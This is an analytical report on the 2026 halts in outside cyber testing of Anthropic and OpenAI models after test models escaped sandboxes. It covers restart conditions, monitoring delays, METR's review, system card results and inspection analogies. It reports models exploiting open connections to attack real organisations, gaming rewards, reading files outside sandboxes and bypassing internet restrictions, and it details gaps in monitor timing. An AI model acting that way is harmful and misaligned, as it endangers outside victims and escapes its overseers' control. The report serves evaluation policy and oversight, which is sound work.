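
On 23 July, Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations. It resumed internal ones after what it describes as a brief pause, but kept external cyber tests of pre-release models on hold for longer. On 31 August it announced that the external tests had also resumed but did not say on which day, so their suspension lasted at most 39 days.

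The suspension did not cover every kind of outside evaluation. Anthropic's announcements mention cyber tests but not tests of biological risk or alignment. Customers could also still use the released models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The pause covered higher-risk training tasks for pre-release models and lasted several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

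Irregular paused the affected evaluations. UK AISI stopped related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, but it soon returned to pre-release work by testing GPT-6 Astra.

Dey noted for Reuters that OpenAI slowed more of its own work than Anthropic did. In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many tests and training runs involving Astra were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

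These measures applied to OpenAI's research systems, but outside evaluators usually run tests on their own machines. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stopping rules with outside testers. It did not announce a general suspension of their work.

### The conditions for restarting

Before restarting outside cyber testing, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By September it was describing these practices as requirements. They are a response to failures at Irregular, UK AISI and OpenAI.

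| Condition | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed sandbox, with no outside connection except to the model's API | Irregular's machines had an open connection that nobody had noticed | The model cannot use online resources that a real attacker would have |
| An attempt by the model to escape the sandbox before the test, under close human supervision | OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown flaw | More time and staff |
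| Confirmation that the task has a solution | Models looked elsewhere when they could not reach a target or see a permitted solution | The test shows less about how a model behaves when it is stuck |
| A prompt that states the permitted targets, actions and network limits | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to search | A criminal would not give the model these limits |
| Live monitoring that ends the run and alerts a human if the model leaves the permitted scope | Runs continued for hours or days before anyone noticed | A false alarm can cut short a legitimate attempt |

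The sealed sandbox does the most to prevent a repeat of the Irregular incidents, but it also makes tests the least realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can miss a threat. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reported this defence alongside the company's admission that it had opened the connection by mistake. The argument is a good reason to allow controlled access in some tests, but it doesn't justify an open connection that the evaluator doesn't know about.

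Anthropic allows exceptions. If a test of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. Evaluators could also reduce the need for access by installing common tools in the sandbox beforehand. That would have met UK AISI's stated reason for opening the connection, but a test without internet access could not reproduce an attack that depends on searching for information about a real target.

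Sealing the sandbox also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model tested in September scores lower than one tested in June, the newer model may be weaker, or it may have lacked internet access that the older one had. A report should therefore state whether the evaluator gave the model internet access.

Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas the claim about access would be false, as it was in Irregular's tests, and a model that discovers this may doubt the rest of the prompt. Some evidence suggests that clearer limits would help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 attack with added clues that the model had no permission, the model went ahead much less often. The reruns of Mythos 5 were less encouraging, so evaluators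 can't rely on the wording of a prompt alone.

Capability testers lose little information by screening out impossible tasks, since these don't measure a model's skill. But several models behaved worst when they were stuck, and safety testers need to know about that. It is better to study this behavior in a simulated exercise, like the one Anthropic has since added, than on a network from which a model might reach the internet.

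OpenAI estimates that its live monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. That could be too slow for an incident like the one involving Mythos 5, whose malicious software was online for only about an hour and ran on 15 systems in that time.

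Anthropic's internal classifier avoids this delay by blocking a suspicious action before it happens, ending the task and then alerting a human. The practices for outside evaluators require a monitor that ends the exercise, but do not require it to block the action first. Anthropic should probably add that requirement for any test with internet access.

The conditions leave two other gaps. Anthropic has not named an independent body to check that evaluators follow the conditions. It was also still writing similar rules for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for purposes other than evaluation. Those partners may give the model less reason to attack anything, but they also use it without its normal filters.

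### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused work again in late September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a wider pause on "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

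Taken literally, this would include outside cyber tests, which nearly always give the model tools. But OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it applied the pause to outside evaluators, and it may have meant only work on its own systems, as in July and August. An evaluator's contract or correspondence with OpenAI would show which it meant, but neither is public.

The end date is also unclear. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident additional safeguards were in place. Gray Swan later published a result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that at least some work had resumed. The result does not show when it resumed, or whether outside testers ever had to stop.

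### METR's independent review

Anthropic said on 30 July that it was talking to METR about an independent investigation, and on 9 September it announced that they had signed an agreement. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and could interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

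METR's two autumn reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The November review did not cover the hacking incidents either, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* pointed out.

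METR's investigation could answer questions that the companies' accounts leave open. It could check whether Anthropic's searches missed any more incidents and give a second opinion on whether the models had identified the organisations they were attacking as real. If METR can see both companies' records, it could also reconstruct the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Until it publishes, the public explanation of the Claude incidents comes almost entirely from those two companies, which share responsibility for them.

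METR has checked its own evaluations for similar problems. On 31 August, METR (2026) said an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its tests, and promised a fuller account. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's first scan missed an incident.

UK AISI wants METR to review its incident as well. In August the two were still working out the scope, and Anthropic planned a separate analysis of how Mythos 5 had behaved in UK AISI's tests.

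## What a suspension does to trust

Customers and regulators learned of the July incidents a week after Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations. They had to decide what the halt meant for the models they were already using and for upcoming ones. They could plausibly conclude that Anthropic acted responsibly, that the halt left a gap in the evidence, or that outside assurance lasts only as long as the developer allows it.

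### Responsible conduct, missing evidence or borrowed permission

Suspending the tests was arguably the responsible choice, because nobody yet knew how many test runs had reached real organisations, so each new run put outsiders at risk. Anthropic stopped testing at the first suspicious transcripts, before any victim had complained.

Anthropic also used the time to search its recent internal evaluations, and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had exploited, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It had also stopped work earlier in the year for less dramatic reasons. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. By its own account, then, Anthropic sometimes stops work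 when it finds a fault.

Even a well-motivated suspension leaves new models without outside test results. Developers can keep training and selling models in the meantime, so the risk continues while the evidence about it goes out of date. Internal tests may not fill the gap. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that external evaluators caught the recent incidents and its internal evaluations did not. This gives the evaluators too much credit for the July incidents, which Anthropic found itself by searching transcripts. But it is true of UK AISI's incident, and of a milder case in which a testing partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox and then discovered that the older Fable 5 had used the same flaw.

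Anthropic chose when outside cyber testing of its unreleased models would stop, wrote the conditions for restarting it, and announced the restart afterwards. An evaluator that disagreed could not have continued, because it needed Anthropic's permission to access the models. A customer might reasonably conclude that the supply of independent evidence depends on the company being evaluated.

Evaluators and governments can also hold up testing. UK AISI stopped some of its own tests after its incident, and the White House reportedly held up the institute's access to new models in September. Outside assurance before release can therefore fail at several points, only some of which the developer controls.

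All three readings can be true at once. Anthropic may have been right to stop, and stopping may also have left customers with less evidence and shown how much control Anthropic has over the supply of it. The system cards partly show how much evidence customers lost.

### Which outside cyber tests took place

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, the day after it stopped testing. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it announced the restart. The two 5.1 models have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users.

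Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and the later card describe these outside cyber tests.

| Model | Tester | What it tested | Version | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | UK AISI | Attacks on three simulated networks | Early checkpoints | Completed one network in 8 of 10 attempts and neither of the others |
| Opus 5 | Trajectory Labs | Safeguards, for about 100 hours | Earlier snapshot | Got one task done; found no new universal jailbreak |
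| Opus 5 | 10a Labs | Safeguards, for about 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | Earlier snapshot | No successful jailbreak |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Safeguards, with 150 automated attempts per task | Earlier snapshot | No task completed |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs | Safeguards, for about 74 hours | Final snapshot, by the card's general rule | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | Safeguards, with over 6,700 prompts | Same | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
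| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | Safeguards, with 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | Same | No working exploit; useful answers to two questions |

Anthropic gives no dates for these tests. This hardly matters for Opus 5, because the results appeared in a card published one day after the halt. UK AISI must have finished its work by then, and the halt can have shortened testing before release by only about a day. The card therefore shows no gap in outside cyber testing for Opus 5.

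UK AISI's test of Opus 5 shows what an outside test can add. Anthropic concluded from its own benchmarks that Opus 5 fell short of Mythos 5 in cyber ability, especially at turning software flaws into working attacks. UK AISI found the two models about equally capable on its simulated networks. On one network with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Both findings may be right, because turning flaws into attacks and moving through a network are different skills. But a bank worried about intruders on its network would have underestimated Opus 5 if it had seen only Anthropic's summary.

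The card for Mythos 5.1 gave customers no comparable second opinion, even though the model was better at cyberattacks than Opus 5. Anthropic ran all four of the card's tests of cyber capability. The card has no results from UK AISI's networks or from a benchmark that Irregular designed and Anthropic had run on Opus 5. In a test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded fully in 98% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5.

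The halt may not be why UK AISI was denied early access to Mythos 5.1. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave early access to similar American organisations but not to UK AISI. Those organisations may have run cyber tests that Anthropic left out of the card. IT Pro also reports that UK AISI did not get access to another Anthropic model three weeks after the restart, so the halt cannot fully explain its exclusion. Anthropic has not given a reason, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The evidence does support the narrower claim that Anthropic published no outside test of Mythos 5.1's cyber capability when it released the model.

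It is also unclear when the safeguard tests on Fable 5.1 took place. If the testers had the final snapshot, they probably worked late in the summer, so either the halt didn't cover tests with the safeguards on or they did the work after the restart. The snapshot may also have been ready before 23 July. The dates of the snapshot and the tests would show which explanation is right.

Outside work on other risks probably continued. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days to assess how far it could automate AI research. It compared the model with Opus 5, which suggests that at least part of the work came after 24 July. Two days after Anthropic's halt began, UK AISI was still running cyber tests on Mythos 5, which had already been released.

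### When the filters answer for the model

Customers can also lose evidence while testing continues. In the September card, Anthropic says that external evaluations must now run with its blocking classifiers on. When these classifiers detect a cyber request, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection in coding tasks, the attacks' success rate against Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8, an older model, had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. A customer who took 9.26% as a measure of Fable 5.1 would have been judging it mostly by Opus 4.8's responses.

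This is a fair test of the product, since users get the same fallback. Evaluators learn little from it about what Fable 5.1 could do if someone removed or bypassed the classifiers. Anthropic's rules for restarting cyber tests still allow some evaluators to use models with reduced safeguards, so the requirement presumably doesn't apply to every capability test. If it did, outsiders could test the classifiers but would have to rely on Anthropic's own account of what the model can do without them.

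The safeguard tests of Fable 5.1 show why those abilities matter. Trajectory Labs split some attacks into harmless-looking requests that hid the target and the overall aim from the model. In four sessions the testers produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help, which an outside capability test could check.

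### How much a missing report should change a judgement

A simple calculation shows why the reason for a halt matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real model or test.

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious dangerous capability that its safeguards don't block. An outside test would catch 70% of such cases and give a false alarm on 5% of safe models. If the evaluator reports nothing wrong, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to:

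(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%

Now suppose the developer halts testing and no report arrives. If halts are just as common with safe models as with dangerous ones, the customer has learned nothing and the chance stays at 10%. But suppose that halts happen in 40% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones, perhaps because alarming early results make developers nervous. The halt is then a warning in itself:

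(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 18%

| What the customer learns | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The test found nothing | 3.4% |
| A rushed test, able to catch only 30% of dangerous cases, found nothing | 7.6% |
| There was no test, for a reason unrelated to danger | 10% |
| There was no test, and halts are twice as common with dangerous models | 18% |
| The test raised an alarm | 61% |

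Even a suspension with an innocent cause leaves the risk at about three times what it would be after a clean report, so a customer has reason to be more cautious without suspecting the developer of anything. A hurried test does little to help, which matters when a model is released one day after an announcement that testing has resumed.

This calculation depends on how much more often halts happen with dangerous models than with safe ones, not on how often they happen overall. A customer learns a good deal about a model from a halt that follows alarming behavior by the model, but nothing from one caused by a power cut at the evaluator's office.

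Anthropic's halt falls between these cases. The incidents involved other models and an open internet connection, so they are weak evidence about Fable 5.1 in particular. But Anthropic also blamed the way its models had reasoned and their willingness to do harm to finish a task, and a new model from the same company might share those faults. Anthropic reached a similar view of its own risk, raising its rating of overall alignment risk from "very low" in the Opus 5 card to "low" in the September card because the incidents had made it less certain. OpenAI's August slowdown deserved a larger adjustment, since OpenAI linked it to the cyber abilities of the unreleased model itself.

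A stated reason helps only if people believe it. Suppose a customer who has heard about the halt puts the chance at 10% if the cause was innocent and 18.2% if it wasn't. If the customer is 75% confident that it was innocent, their overall estimate is about 12% (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 18.2). If an independent investigator confirms the innocent explanation and the customer's confidence rises to 95%, the estimate falls to 10.4%. Such confirmation can remove most of the extra suspicion, but it can't replace the missing test. METR's review of the incidents could provide this confirmation for Anthropic.

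### What people made of the restart

Anthropic announced the restart in a long post on 31 August, but news outlets disagreed about whether testing had already resumed. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, wrote that outside cyber testing had resumed. IT Pro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was removing the pause and had confirmed that it "will begin testing again". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) reported that the company had not specified when the pause on external evaluations would end.

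Gizmodo's mistake is easy to understand. Near the top of the post, Anthropic says that it paused external tests and that internal ones are running again. It mentions the external restart much further down, in a passage about rules for partners. Reuters seems to have made a smaller mistake by applying "several weeks" to the external tests, when Anthropic had used it for training. If journalists who had read the announcement could not agree on whether outsiders were testing the models, many customers probably couldn't tell either. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by including two dates in the first paragraph.

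Gizmodo was sceptical about motives too. It welcomed the pause as a good place to start but accused Anthropic and OpenAI of paying lip service to a slowdown while they kept building new models. Anthropic released its strongest model the next day, which fits that accusation. Gizmodo also suggested that the hacks were good publicity because they advertised how powerful the models were. This is harder to test, since almost anything a company does after an incident could count as publicity.

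Officials have said more about access than about the suspension. Reuters reported that EU regulators were in talks with both companies but quoted no regulators on the suspension. The European Commission's formal requests of 29 August asked developers about independent evaluations, though nothing connects the requests specifically to Anthropic's suspension. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September, after the newer 5.1 had come out.

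British officials worried that their institute might lose access for good. *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of the Financial Times story by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, quotes a government source who feared that UK AISI would stop getting the newest models. Some officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access. An unexplained refusal seems to have troubled these officials more than a temporary halt to testing.

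Nobody appears to have measured whether customers, regulators or the public trusted Anthropic more or less after the halt. The press coverage and anonymous comments show what some people thought, but not how common their views were or whether anyone acted on them.

### The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Customers reacted much more visibly when they lost a product. On 12 June the White House directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. According to Minval Politika's summary, they were off the global market for several weeks.

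Two days after the order, more than a hundred cyber and technology executives wrote to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director asking them to lift it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, which competes with Anthropic, said the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 signatures on what was apparently the same letter, organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief.

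The dispute was partly about how to interpret a test. Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 write proofs of concept, small programs that demonstrate a software flaw. Attackers can use these programs, but security teams also need them to understand and fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. Stamos thought other companies' models could do the same.

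Anthropic said that its own staff and outside researchers had tested Fable 5 for jailbreaks before its release. The testing didn't prevent the order, and most of the people arguing about the order could not read the finding behind it. Outside tests are less useful in a crisis if only a few people can see the results. A short public statement of what the jailbreak did and didn't allow would have given both sides something to check.

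Bloomberg Government also reported a cyber lawyer's concern that developers would become less willing to cooperate with government testers. The lawyer, who spoke anonymously, asked why another company would want to take part if Anthropic believed the government's tests were inaccurate and the government still acted on them so aggressively. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, predicted that companies would start competing for regulators' favour instead of customers'. These are predictions, but voluntary testing does depend on developers' trust in evaluators as well as customers' trust in developers.

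Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, was more concerned about lost time. She said that companies had been using Mythos to find their own weaknesses before attackers had similar tools, and that the restriction left them less time to do so.

None of this measures trust in testing. The June order stopped a product, and people complained because they could no longer do their work. The July halt took nothing away from them, so their relative silence could mean that they trusted Anthropic, that they didn't care about outside tests or that they hadn't noticed. The letter's signatories were also volunteers who already opposed the order. A survey of security buyers before and after a halt would be better evidence, as would a change in what insurers charged companies that used the model.

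The two episodes suggest that customers highly value having the model. A rule that withdrew products whenever testing stopped would meet strong resistance, some of it justified.

### When drug and audit inspectors could not get in

Older industries have gone without inspections too, although none of their experiences closely matches a few weeks without AI tests.

In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) postponed most inspections of foreign drug factories and routine domestic ones because of the pandemic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted three foreign inspections between March and the start of October that year, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years.

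The pandemic paused inspections for reasons unrelated to how well any particular factory made its drugs, so the pause resembles the innocent halt in the worked example. A missed inspection was no reason to think worse of a factory, but it left everyone knowing less about it. The FDA asked factories for records, used reports from foreign regulators and tested samples of drugs. It considered these methods useful but not equivalent to an inspection. When it needed an inspection before approving a new product, it could delay the decision, whereas an AI developer whose outside tests stop is free to release the model anyway.

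Accounting offers evidence on longer gaps. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after Enron, inspects the auditors of companies listed on American exchanges, including foreign auditors. Some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not.

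The auditors open to inspection were tougher on their clients. They more often warned that a company might not survive or reported serious weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Governments had decided which auditors were open to inspection, so the difference is unlikely to be explained by bad auditors choosing to avoid it. But the countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways.

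The result fits the Gujarat trial, where rechecking was also part of what made auditors more truthful. But Lamoreaux studied auditors who could expect no inspection for years. An AI developer that expects evaluators back within weeks has much less reason to relax its standards. The study also concerns oversight of auditors, and frontier AI has barely any equivalent for its evaluators. It applies most closely to those evaluators, whose standards may slip even while testing continues if nobody can ever examine how they work.

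The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 eventually limited these gaps. Under the act, a company can lose its listing on American exchanges if the board cannot inspect its auditor for a set number of consecutive years. In 2022 the board gained access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. Other pressures may have contributed, but the law meant that refusing access put companies' American listings at risk.

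### Keeping assurance alive during a halt

The easiest improvement would be to date every finding. A system card could give the first and last day of each outside test, the model version and which safeguards were on. Readers could then see whether a test came before, during or after a suspension, and how much the model had changed since. A model's schedule is not very secret once the model is on sale, though developers might still object to revealing it.

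Developers should also list the outside tests they would normally have commissioned but didn't, and give the reason. In the September card, Anthropic could have said that UK AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1. If the American government had asked for the test not to happen and Anthropic could not disclose that, it could at least have said that it was unable to give the reason. Such a disclosure would be uncomfortable, but customers found out from the Financial Times anyway, which left them suspicious and without an explanation.

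If the fault lies with the first evaluator, for example because Irregular's test environment is unsafe, a second one with separate machines can take over some of the work. But the second evaluator's tests can go wrong too. UK AISI had its own set-up, and its tests still went wrong that summer, within days of Anthropic's discovery. A useful backup needs its own infrastructure, and someone has to inspect it before an emergency. Keeping an evaluator ready for work that may never come also costs money.

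When no outside set-up is safe enough, the developer could run an outside evaluator's test on its own machines. Anthropic did this with Irregular's benchmark for Opus 5, though not because of a suspension. The evaluator could make the test more independent by choosing the tasks, watching the runs and scoring the complete transcripts. The developer could still influence the result, for instance by supplying a different version of the model, so this would be weaker than a proper outside test but much better than having no result in the card.

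With these measures, customers know what evidence is missing, but a developer can still release a model without it. To prevent that, the developer would have to commit in advance to conditions for release. For example, it could promise not to put a model that is clearly better at hacking than its predecessor on general sale until an outsider has tested a near-final version with the safeguards off. If testing stopped, the developer would delay the release or limit it to vetted users.

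Anthropic already limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and puts stricter filters on Fable 5.1, but it does not make wider access depend on a completed outside test. The main objection to such a rule is that one evaluator's broken sandbox could hold up a whole company, and a rival without the rule would gain from the delay. A time limit would reduce the problem. After, say, 30 days without a qualified evaluator, the developer could go ahead if it published the reason and kept the tighter restrictions in place.

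The conditions should apply to new models, and to existing ones only when there is specific evidence of danger. Otherwise, security teams that depend on a model would lose it every time a test environment failed, just as they lost one in June for a different reason. Waiting longer for an improved model is easier for them than losing a tool in the middle of a job.
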